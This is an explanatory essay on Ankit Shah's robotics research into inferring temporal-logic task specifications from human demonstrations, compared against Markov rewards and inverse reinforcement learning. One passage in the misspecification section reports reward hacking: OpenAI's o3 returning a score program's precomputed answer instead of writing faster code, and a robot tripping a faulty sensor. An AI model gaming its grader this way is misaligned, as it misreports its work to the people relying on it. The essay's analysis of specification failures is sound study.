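# Ankit Shah's case for formal specifications over reward functions in learning human intent

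## What does Ankit Shah argue about teaching machines what people want?

Ankit Shah is a roboticist who studies how people can teach tasks to robots without writing code. Shah's papers often use the example of setting a dinner table. A person lays out a mug, a glass, a spoon, a fork, a knife, a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl while a robot observes. The robot then has to set the table itself, so it must work out which features of the demonstration the person required and which were incidental. The person placed the small plate before the bowl because the bowl sits on top of it. If the person placed the fork before the mug, that could be a house rule, or the fork could have been nearer.

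Shah, working with co-authors at MIT and later at Brown University, argues that a robot should represent a task as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Most earlier work instead used a numerical reward for being in the right situation. Because a few demonstrations are rarely enough to determine which formula the teacher has in mind, Shah argues that the robot should keep several candidates and give each a probability.

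Ankit Jayesh Shah completed a doctorate at MIT under Julie Shah, head of MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, with the thesis *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021). Ankit Shah then held a postdoctoral post at Brown, working with Stefanie Tellex, George Konidaris and Michael Littman. The Org's page *Ankit Shah*, an unofficial entry in a commercial directory, lists the current post as research scientist at The AI Institute since October 2023. The institute now calls itself the Robotics & AI Institute, according to Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025).

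These are co-authored robotics papers. The titles on Shah's online publication list concern robots, planning and ways of explaining what a model has learned, and none is about AI risk. Shah doesn't discuss AI risk in the research statement *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices* either, so any lesson for aligning advanced AI is the reader's own inference. In that statement, Shah uses "aligned" to describe a robot whose concepts match those of its human teacher.

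### States, rewards and formulas

Researchers in robot learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) give a small example in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, in which a robot can reach a fork, a bowl and a plate. Each state specifies which of the three objects are correctly in place, so there are eight states. Each action is a choice of which object to place next. For example, placing the bowl changes the state from one where the bowl is not in place to one where it is.

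A reward function assigns a number to each state. A designer might choose 1 for any state with the bowl in place and 0 for the rest. In reinforcement learning, the robot then learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A state is "Markov" if, once you know it, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. Where the bowl will land depends on where the gripper holds it now, whatever route it took. A reward function on states also depends only on the current state, which is not enough for some tasks. In *Robots Can Learn by Playing Copycat with Humans*, an interview for AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, Shah mentions a patrol route that passes certain waypoints before the robot comes home. If the state is just the robot's position, a reward for being at home is the same for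 a robot that visited every waypoint and for one that never left. The patrol is a non-Markov task because judging it requires the history.

Designers do not have to write the reward function by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized in 2000, an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains recorded behavior. If a person always leaves the bowl on the plate and never on the bare table, IRL will tend to assign the first state a higher reward. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, repeat a complaint from earlier robotics work that recovering a statement of the task from such a reward function is not trivial. A high reward for a state does not show whether the teacher required that state or merely preferred it.

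Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, lets a designer state the demand outright. Its building blocks are propositions, true-or-false facts about one moment, such as "the bowl is in place". A labeling function ties them to the physical world: it takes the robot's state, for instance the measured positions of the objects, and returns the truth value of each proposition. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) has the example of a mobile robot and the proposition "The robot is in the lab." As the robot drives around, different propositions become true, and an LTL formula describes the resulting sequence. Three operators do most of the work in Shah's papers (the sign ¬ means "not"):

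- G, "globally" or "always". G ¬Fork holds if the fork is out of place at every step, which amounts to a ban on placing it.
- F, "eventually". F Bowl holds if the bowl is in place at some step, sooner or later.
- U, "until". ¬Bowl U Plate holds if the bowl stays off the table until the plate is on it. It also requires that the plate does arrive.

The three, joined with "and", make a specification, a formula that separates acceptable executions of the task from unacceptable ones. The formula applies to the whole execution, so two robots can finish with identical tables and one can still have failed because it put the bowl down first.

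### The argument

Shah's case begins with the observation that apprentices can recognize a correct execution of a task long before they have the skill to produce it. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), which he wrote with Kamath and colleagues, gives the example of showing a friend a quest-based video game. The friend will understand what completing a mission involves, including its sub-quests, well before being able to complete one. Most earlier research on learning from demonstration did not try to give robots this ability. The robot instead learned either a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, or a reward. A policy contains no standard for judging someone else's attempt, and although a reward can be used to score one, it doesn't specify which scores are acceptable.

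In the 2021 extension, Shah and colleagues say that a robot that has the standard first could explore ways of doing the task with more focus, since it could discard failures by itself, and could find good executions that no teacher had demonstrated. It could also show its objective to the people around it, which a pure imitator cannot do. They consider this most valuable where mistakes have serious consequences, as in manufacturing or disaster response.

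One of the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper fairly objects that the experiments do not involve the kind of task that motivates the method. In one, a simulated agent visits points of interest on a two-dimensional plane while avoiding threats, and in the other, the task is setting a table. People who can judge these tasks can generally do them too. The extension comes closer, because the model learns to judge combat flying exercises from an expert's verdicts and never has to fly one. But none of this work tests the claim about human apprentices. The engineering case does not depend on that claim, because a separate standard of acceptability is useful to a robot whether or not people learn to judge a task before they can do it.

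Shah, Li and Shah (2020) find in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* that earlier research on designing rewards to match a user's intent has mostly assumed Markov rewards. Their examples include inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and methods that learn a reward from a person's choices between pairs of executions. Many ordinary tasks fit this assumption badly. Objects that stack have to be placed in order, and social convention may impose an order even when physics does not. In a factory, a worker has to complete every subcomponent before the final assembly. To verify properties like these, Shah told AFCEA, "you have to look at the history of states".

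The dinner table illustrates this less clearly than the patrol does. If the state records which objects are in place, a designer can discourage the wrong order by penalizing "bowl in place, plate missing", and no memory is needed. How much history a task involves, and how strong the complaint about rewards is, therefore depend partly on what the designer has put into the state.

Shah and colleagues want to spare people the job of expressing a wish that depends on what happened earlier as numbers assigned to the present state, but they still use rewards. Their method ends by converting formulas into a reward that a standard learning algorithm can use. They also credit others with using LTL formulas as goals for reinforcement learning, though in that work the user supplied one definite formula.

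The last step concerns ambiguity. If the teacher places the dishes before the cutlery in every demonstration, that could be coincidence or convention. Shah and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would keep both hypotheses in mind while doing the task. Asking experts does not remove the problem, since two culinary experts may hold strong and opposite opinions. For this reason, the 2018 inference method already returned a probability distribution over formulas. In the 2020 work, the robot plans with that distribution, which the authors call a belief.

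The three-object table shows what a belief does. Shah and colleagues give the robot two candidate formulas:

- Formula 1, with probability 0.3: never place the fork, eventually place the bowl, and keep the bowl off the table until the plate is there.
- Formula 2, with probability 0.7: never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl.

A robot that acted only on the more likely formula could put down the bowl and stop, but by its own estimate it would have a 30% chance of having done the task wrong. Placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving the fork alone takes one more action and satisfies both formulas, because every execution that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the looser one. (The paper states this implication backwards, but the behavior it recommends is right.) In MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, Shah describes the robot as "essentially hedging its bets"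 about what the teacher intends. In the full eight-object task, 30 demonstrations still left 25 candidate formulas.

Hedging can even recover a rule that no single candidate contains. Shah's illustration for AFCEA has three incomplete formulas: dinner plate before small plate, small plate before bowl, and dinner plate before bowl. A robot that satisfies all three stacks the objects in the one correct order. This works because the formulas are compatible. When the two culinary experts disagree, there may be no execution that satisfies both, so someone has to decide what satisfying a belief should mean. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that trying to satisfy many candidates at once can make a robot less flexible, because it may obey restrictions the teacher never intended.

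At the same 2018 conference, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues also inferred non-Markov specifications from demonstrations, in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Shah's work is more distinctive in how it carries the uncertainty from this inference into the robot's plan and then into the questions the robot asks its teacher.

### Experts as teachers

Shah's practical aim is for experts to teach machines directly, much as they would train a human apprentice. Shah told AFCEA that deploying a robot now involves a long phase in which software engineers interview the experts and "act as translators between experts and the systems". This leads to many mistakes, and sound specifications are hard to get. In the thesis, Shah explains that the need is urgent because nobody can foresee exactly what job a robot will have in homes, in space exploration or in factories that make many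 different products, so someone on the spot has to be able to change the job.

LTL is precise, but Shah and colleagues consider it often unwieldy for the average user, so the robot uses the formulas internally and teachers don't have to write them. Demonstrations come naturally to people but are ambiguous. Shah proposes letting people teach in the way that suits them and representing the ambiguity as a belief over formulas that are each unambiguous. The teacher can also steer the robot remotely, or watch it attempt the task and mark whether the attempt is acceptable, and all of these inputs update the same belief. When the COVID-19 pandemic restricted access to the laboratory, the group switched from physical demonstrations to remote commands and kept the framework.

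Shah also expects the approach to help with trust. In the research statement, Shah describes lack of trust as a main obstacle to automation that leads people to misuse robots or leave them unused. Shah hopes to build "calibrated trust" through data-efficient learning and transparent policies. Formulas have an advantage here because an expert can read them. In the work on flight missions, the commander could trace the model's reasoning when its verdict differed from the commander's own.

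Shah reports that human teachers trained a robot by demonstration better than a simulated teacher did. Shah takes this as a sign that people act differently when they teach a task than when they just perform it, and lists modeling that difference as an open problem. If this is right, demonstrations are more than samples of acceptable behavior, and they contain hints that the robot does not yet use.

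The engineer-translator probably doesn't disappear altogether. Shah and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the propositions and the labeling function are known in advance, and the 2020 papers keep that assumption. So somebody still has to decide that "the bowl is in place" is a relevant fact and write the test for it. If the teacher cares about something that no proposition covers, such as setting the glasses down gently, no formula the robot considers can include it. Shah touches on this problem in the research statement, proposing that a robot should be able to answer "when do you consider the bowl to be placed correctly?" An answer would let the teacher discover a bad test, but not necessarily fix it.

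At Brown, Shah and colleagues then worked with spoken-style instructions, where the user's own words supply more of the vocabulary. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) used large language models to turn navigation commands into LTL formulas, in places for which the system had no earlier language data. Liu, Yang and colleagues evaluated it on 21 city-scale environments, and a physical robot followed 52 different commands in two indoor ones. *Lang2LTL-2*, by Liu, Shah and colleagues, extended the approach to commands about spatial relations, using models that process images as well as text. But navigation is a favorable case, because its propositions are mostly about being at a named place, and it is much easier to supply a test for that than for whether someone has laid a table properly.

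## Can a temporal logic formula say what a reward cannot?

Shah's patrol example shows what a Markov reward misses. A robot starts at a base, S, and must visit waypoint W1 before waypoint W2, returning to base after each visit. Roads connect the base to each waypoint, but no road connects the waypoints directly. The route S-W1-S-W2-S is correct, and S-W2-S-W1-S is wrong.

Both routes contain the same four steps: out to W1, back from W1, out to W2, and back from W2. A Markov reward function gives each step a reward that doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the two routes have the same total reward.

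Discounting later rewards breaks the tie but doesn't solve the problem. Let P be the value of a round trip to W1 that starts now, Q the value of a round trip to W2, and γ the discount per step, a number below 1. The correct route earns P + γ²Q and the wrong one earns Q + γ²P, so the correct route earns more only if P is larger than Q. But if P is larger, a robot that goes to W1 twice earns P + γ²P, which is more than either, so no choice of numbers makes the correct route the best of the three.

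The LTL formula (¬W2 U W1) and F W2 distinguishes the two routes. It holds when the robot stays away from W2 until it has reached W1, and the robot eventually reaches W2.

### Adding a little memory

A reward can do the same job if it has some memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed the reward machine for this purpose in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine is a finite automaton with a few states of its own. It moves between them according to which propositions are true, and gives reward according to its current state.

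Shah and colleagues turn a formula into such a machine by "progression". After each step they rewrite the formula as whatever must still hold from the next step on. For the patrol, this produces four states:

| Machine state | Still required | If the robot reaches W1 | If the robot reaches W2 | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (¬W2 U W1) and F W2 | W1 seen | Failed | 0 |
| W1 seen | F W2 | no change | Done | 0 |
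| Done | nothing | no change | no change | 1 |
| Failed | cannot be satisfied | no change | no change | −1 |

The correct route takes the machine from "start" to "W1 seen" to "done" and earns a reward of 1. The wrong route takes it straight to "failed" and earns −1.

The robot's position and the machine's state can be treated together as one combined state. With three positions and four machine states, there are twelve combined states. The reward depends only on the current combined state, so it is Markov again. The robot can also act correctly without further memory, because "at base, start" and "at base, W1 seen" are now different states. *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state, can then learn the task.

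The important difference is between objectives that depend only on the present step and those that depend on history. A formula depends on history, and so does the reward machine compiled from it. This is also true of PUnS, Shah's planning method. Shah and colleagues show that every PUnS problem is equivalent to a reward machine combined with the robot's environment. To get this equivalence, they limit the formulas to combinations of clauses that a finite run can confirm, such as F W2, and clauses that a finite run can refute, such as G ¬Fork.

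For the dinner table, a penalty for the state "bowl in place, plate missing" is enough, without any such machine. Objects stay where the robot puts them, so that state occurs only if the robot placed the bowl first. A designer could give a reward of 1 for a finished table and subtract 2 for placing the bowl while the plate is absent. A correct run would then total 1 and a run in the wrong order −1. The real task stacks a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl, so it needs two such penalties, whereas the machine compiled from the single most likely formula had 193 states.

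The penalty and the formula would differ if the robot could also remove objects. Putting the plate down, taking it away and then placing the bowl satisfies ¬Bowl U Plate, because the plate was down before the bowl was placed. The penalty would still apply, and a teacher who wants the bowl to sit on a plate would probably want it to.

### What the theorems establish

The patrol is one case of a general result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can capture.

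Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. If the state is only the robot's coordinates, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. To see why, suppose there are just two states and two actions, and the robot should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both earn the maximum, each action must be a best choice in each state, so a policy that repeats one action everywhere also earns the maximum. The formula G Up or G Down or G Left or G Right avoids the problem, given propositions for the direction of each move.

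Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of their small test environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, they assume that rewards don't depend on history, so their theorem doesn't apply to reward machines.

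Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three further kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly miss:

- **Several objectives at once.** A single reward can only represent a weighted sum of the objectives. It cannot represent "safety first, then speed", or "do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst".
- **Caution about risk.** Someone may prefer a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. No second Markov reward turns the first into the standard risk-averse version of itself, at least for the discount factors people normally use.
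- **Keeping options open.** "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the robot could do, whatever it actually does. A designer can write a suitable reward for one known environment, but no single reward works in all of them.

LTL doesn't help with the last kind, as Skalse and Abate point out in a footnote, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Other temporal logics can describe what could happen.

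These results depend on a demanding definition of expressing a task. If a task is just one desired policy, and that policy is deterministic and needs no memory, there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of the others therefore matters. I find their requirement reasonable for robots, though it makes rewards look less expressive than they would to someone who can compute the optimal policy.

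In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues ask when rewards are enough. They start from the four standard axioms of rational preference, which concern choices between gambles. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy all four, a utility function over histories exists, and the reward for each step can be the utility that the step adds. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a Markov reward, they need a fifth axiom: putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

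The patrol violates the fifth axiom. If the robot has not been to W1, neither going to W2 nor staying at base completes the task, so the difference between them is zero. If a trip to W1 comes before each, going to W2 completes the task and staying at base does not. The difference is then positive, and multiplying zero by a factor cannot produce it.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, show how to translate several formal languages, including regular expressions and versions of LTL for finite runs, into reward machines. They prove that the resulting machine gives exactly the reward the formulas define. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although they report that existing tools work well in practice.

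*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL over infinite runs. An example is the formula G F W1, which requires the robot to keep returning to W1 forever. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a reward machine can preserve the optimal policies for such objectives if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. It also proves that memoryless rewards cannot do this in general.

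### What rewards do better

A formula is either true or false of a run. Suppose three patrol routes all visit the waypoints in order, and take 5, 8 and 12 minutes. A formula that requires only this order rates them equally, while a reward that subtracts a point per minute ranks them. Adding a deadline to the formula would only split the routes into two groups. More generally, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no LTL formula can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

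"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" compares 17 ways of stating objectives and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimize. LTL and reward machines can each express some ordering of policies that the other cannot. Designers can also combine formulas with numerical rewards. Camacho and colleagues let the user assign a number to each of several formulas and add up the numbers for those that hold. The objective can then express degrees of success and trade-offs, but the user has to choose the numbers.

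Formulas can also be harder to learn from. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of tries in an unknown environment only if the formula can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "True for the next two steps" meets this condition, but F h ("eventually reach h") and G ¬q ("never reach q") do not.

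The proof uses a pair of environments. In the first, one of the agent's two actions leads to a good state, h, with a small probability p, the other leads to a bad state, q, with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the two actions. Until the agent sees one of these rare events, it can only guess which environment it is in. To keep the chance of a bad result below δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1−p) samples. With δ at 10%, that is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples is certain to be enough. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because events in the distant future hardly affect the total.

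The theorem covers the patrol formula because it contains F W2. The theorem matters less for Shah's experiments, where each attempt to place an object succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and the robot did not have to wait for rare events. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) confirms that guarantees for general LTL still require usually unknown facts about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. Without these facts, the available guarantees concern what an algorithm learns in the limit.

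### Building tasks from parts

Formulas are easy to combine. If the patrol must also avoid a threat, T, the designer adds "and G ¬T" and leaves the rest unchanged. If the designer instead adds a second reward to the first, the robot can accept a loss on one in exchange for a gain on the other. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) proposes a task language partly because it is difficult to fit several objectives and safety constraints into one reward.

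Combining formulas can make learning harder. The number of machine states in Camacho and colleagues' construction can be as large as the product of the numbers for the separate formulas, though it is often smaller. For example, adding the threat to the patrol still leaves four states, because touching T leads to the same "failed" state as visiting W2 too early.

The structure also speeds up learning. When the robot drives from the base to W1, it can work out what that step would have meant in every machine state and update its estimates for all of them. Shah and colleagues found that a robot trained this way on the table task learned faster, and with less variation between training runs, than one that updated only the current machine state.

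Learned skills can also carry over to new formulas. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used LTL to specify many tasks so that an agent could compose what it had learned, in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018). Liu, Shah and colleagues at Brown pursued this in *Skill Transfer for Temporally-Extended Task Specifications* (2022). Their algorithm, LTL-Transfer, splits learned policies into skills that each achieve one transition in an automaton, then chains those skills to satisfy formulas it has not trained on. After training on 50 formulas in a Minecraft-like grid, it satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones without violating a safety constraint.

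### A precise formula for the wrong task

The designer can still write the wrong formula. This is misspecification, which can happen even if the goal is expressible, meaning that some objective of the given type can capture it. The patrol formula above is misspecified. The robot was supposed to return to base after each visit, but a robot that stops at W2 satisfies the formula because it lacks the clause F (W2 and F S). Formulas inferred from demonstrations can have the same kind of gap.

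Rewards and formulas tend to fail in different ways. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier observation by Littman and others that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A formula doesn't require the designer to choose that figure, but it leaves only two options. If no clause mentions scuffing, the robot receives no penalty for it. If the formula includes G ¬Scuff, a single scuff fails the whole task, and the robot then has no incentive to do the rest well.

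The labeling function is another weak point. If the test for "W1 visited" is a sensor that a passing shadow can trigger, a robot can satisfy the formula without going there. Reinforcement learning tends to find such gaps, and researchers call the result reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described how OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write faster code but instead found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. Writing the goal as "eventually correct and fast" would not have prevented this, because the scoring program would still have marked both propositions true.

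People could catch some of these mistakes by reading the formulas, but formulas are easy to misread. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues studied researchers and learners over two years, using three written surveys and one round in which participants thought aloud. Some participants assumed an "always" that the formula did not contain. Others misread "until", for instance by forgetting that its second condition must eventually come true. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann used a related logic for continuous signals and asked 62 people to judge whether specifications would keep an agent safe and let it win a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average and tended to approve faulty specifications. Those who knew formal methods were often overconfident. Shah's flight commander could follow the model's formulas,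 but these studies suggest that designers should test whether users understand a formula before relying on them to check it.

The same difficulty arises in a debate about general AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of high-stakes systems combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They acknowledge that specifying harm in general is hard, and expect narrower specifications to be useful sooner. Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof covers only the model, and that nobody can model things like the human body accurately enough to obtain strong guarantees about the real threats. Someone setting a dinner table can write a reasonable test for "the bowl is in place", but nobody has a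 comparable test for "no one comes to harm", and temporal logic does not provide one.

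## How does a machine infer a formula from demonstrations, and how does this differ from inferring a reward?

Shah and colleagues introduced Bayesian specification inference in 2018 and extended it in a 2023 journal version. The method uses Bayes' theorem to assign each candidate formula a probability based on the demonstrations. The program starts with a prior probability for each formula and multiplies it by a likelihood, which measures how well the formula accounts for the demonstrations. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

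### From recordings to clauses

In the table task, a motion-capture system records the position of every dinner piece and of the demonstrator's wrists. The labeling function determines which propositions are true at each moment of the recording. For example, "the bowl is in place" is true when the bowl's position and angle are within set tolerances of its marked spot. The rest of the method uses only these propositions, so it needs no record of the demonstrator's actions.

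There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so Shah and colleagues consider only those that fit a template with three parts, joined by "and":

- **What must always hold.** For example, the wrists stay clear of a centerpiece.
- **What must eventually happen.** For example, if the menu calls for a bowl, the bowl is eventually in place.
- **What must come before what.** For example, the small plate stays off the table until the dinner plate is there.

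The "if" conditions let one formula cover several menus. The designer lists the candidate clauses for each part, and the program only has to work out which belong in the formula. The template cannot express "place either the mug or the glass" unless someone defines a proposition for it.

The prior includes each candidate "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the orderings. The first puts all the pieces in a single chain, which allows 40,320 orders for eight pieces. The second allows several separate chains with no order between them, which gives 394,353 possibilities. The third allows forests, in which one piece can precede several others that have no order among themselves, and gives 4,782,969 possibilities. Together with the other clauses of the table task, the forest prior covers about 2.4 billion formulas.

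The program can never find a formula that the prior excludes. The true rule for the table is that the dinner plate comes first, then the small plate, then the bowl, with the other five pieces in any order. A single chain cannot represent this rule, so a prior that allows only single chains would exclude it.

### Why stricter formulas gain

An exact likelihood would require a model of how people move when they have a given formula in mind. Shah and colleagues use a substitute that depends only on the number of clauses. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. They treat all the patterns as equally likely. The more clauses a formula has, the less likely a demonstration is to satisfy it by chance, so they make the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration proportional to 2^N. They took the idea from Tenenbaum's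 "size principle" in research on how people learn concepts. Under that principle, when every example fits a narrow category, the narrow category becomes more probable relative to a broad one.

Take the three-object table again. Formula A is "never the fork, eventually the bowl, plate before bowl", which has three clauses. Formula B drops the ordering and has two. A demonstration that satisfies both has a likelihood proportional to 8 under A and 4 under B, so it doubles the odds of A. Starting from 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the probabilities change as follows:

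| Plate-first demonstrations | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 : 7 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 6 : 7 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12 : 7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 24 : 7 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 48 : 7 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 96 : 7 | 0.93 |

Doubling is correct if a teacher who doesn't care about the order effectively flips a coin to choose it. Such a teacher would put the plate first five times in a row only once in 32 tries. But a teacher who puts the plate first out of habit does so every time, whether or not it is a rule. The five demonstrations are then no evidence for the rule, and the probability of A should still be 0.3, but the program outputs 0.93 in both cases.

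The likelihood also overstates the evidence for long chains. Shah and colleagues include a clause for every pair of pieces in a chain, so a chain of eight has 28 ordering clauses, and one demonstration that follows it multiplies its likelihood by 2^28, or about 268 million. Someone placing eight pieces at random would produce that order once in 40,320 tries on average, which would justify a factor of only 40,320. The two factors differ because the clauses are not independent. If the dinner plate precedes the small plate and the small plate precedes the bowl, the clause "dinner plate before bowl" adds no restriction, but it still doubles the likelihood.

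Shah and colleagues penalize a formula for each demonstration that violates it, with one violation canceling four demonstrations that satisfy it. The machine can therefore still infer a correct formula if the teacher occasionally makes a mistake.

The 2023 version by Shah and colleagues also accepts demonstrations that the teacher has marked as unacceptable. The number of clauses hardly matters for these. If the teacher rejects a run that breaks both A and B, the odds of A fall only to 6/7 of their previous value. But if the teacher rejects a run solely because the bowl came first, that run still satisfies B, so B loses most of its probability. One such rejection is better evidence for the ordering rule than any number of plate-first demonstrations from a teacher who might place the plate first out of habit.

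Scoring billions of formulas is impractical, so the program samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts at one formula and repeatedly proposes another. It always moves if the new formula scores higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. After the five demonstrations above, it would accept a proposed move from A to the lower-scoring B only about 7% of the time. The program estimates each formula's probability as its share of the samples. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, which took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

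### What the 2018 experiments found

To measure success, Shah and colleagues divided the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. Formulas A and B share two of three clauses, so their similarity is 0.67.

In one scenario of the navigation experiment, the simulated agent had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding five randomly placed threats. In another, three of the five points had a fixed order and the other two could be visited at any time. With ten or more demonstrations of the second scenario, the true formula was among the five most probable under both of the priors that allowed it. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, which did worse because it gave too much probability to simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that left out most of the task. The method therefore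 needs its preference for strict formulas. The demonstrator was a program, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with human habits.

The baseline was TempLogIn, an earlier algorithm that searches through formulas from short to long. With three clauses it finished in 33 minutes and found none of the required behavior, and with five or ten it didn't finish within 24 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because TempLogIn also has to infer its propositions, while Shah's program is given them.

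For the table task, six people gave 71 demonstrations. With the separate-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra rule that the fork must come before the spoon. People followed that order in all but four demonstrations. Either the penalty for exceptions was too mild or the sampler never reached a better formula, and Shah and colleagues don't say which.

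The main result is over 90% similarity between the inferred formula and the true one. The true formula for setting the table has 12 clauses, counting all three orderings among the stacked pieces, so a formula that adds one spurious rule still scores 12/13, or 92%. Shah and colleagues note that extra orderings restrict the robot without making it do anything wrong. That is true of a rule to place the fork before the spoon, but a robot following it would fail if the spoon were available and the fork arrived late.

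### Judging flight missions

In the flight study, an expert acting as mission commander judged whether simulated air-combat exercises with 18 friendly aircraft had met three objectives. Shah reports in the research statement that learning from 25 labeled examples produced over 95% agreement with the commander.

The journal version by Shah and colleagues reports 24 missions and weaker results. The F1 scores below combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. For the held-out scores, the program learned from 18 missions and was tested on the other six, in four rotations.

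| Objective | Formulas, same 24 missions | Formulas, held-out | Transformer, held-out | Recurrent network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain air superiority | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Destroy the target in time | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The only scores near 95% come from testing the formulas on the missions they were inferred from. On new missions, a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, did better than the formulas on two of the three objectives. With so few missions, none of these differences is very reliable.

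The formulas had a clearer advantage when the training set contained only successful missions. The transformer then classified every mission as a success, while the formulas correctly classified 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. This matters for teaching robots because people rarely demonstrate what not to do.

The inferred formulas also contained clauses unrelated to the objective. The formula for limiting friendly losses required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Those events often accompanied low losses in the data, just as the fork often preceded the spoon. However, a commander can find such clauses by reading the formula.

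### How inverse reinforcement learning differs

IRL returns a reward function instead of a formula. In an early version, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and learning the task means finding suitable weights.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how a learned reward can fail after a small change in the environment. Their agent must reach a charging tile without touching lava. They used IRL to learn a reward from demonstrations, and the reward produced a safe route. When they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward and discount factor went through the lava. A different discount factor would have prevented this, but a person would have had to notice the problem and change the factor. The formula "never touch lava, and eventually recharge" describes the task correctly in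 both grids.

IRL also makes a stronger assumption about the demonstrator, that they at least approximately maximize the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) allows for noisy behavior but still treats the demonstrator as near-optimal. Shah's method assumes only that the demonstrator usually satisfies the formula, so a slow, roundabout demonstration counts as much as an efficient one. That suits people setting a table, but it ignores evidence in the teacher's choice of path. A teacher who reaches the long way around the centerpiece gives good reason to think it is off limits. The clause that forbids touching it doubles the likelihood in that case, but it does the same when the teacher never had to reach near the centerpiece, which gives almost no reason to think so.

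Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues weigh this evidence by how often random actions would satisfy a formula. If random actions satisfy it with probability p and every demonstration satisfies it, each demonstration multiplies its likelihood by 1/p. That factor is 100 for a rule that random actions break 99 times in 100, and close to 1 for a rule they almost never break. Shah and colleagues note that their own likelihood is the special case in which the demonstrator is nearly perfect and random actions satisfy each of the formula's N clauses independently with probability 1/2, so that p is 1/2^N.

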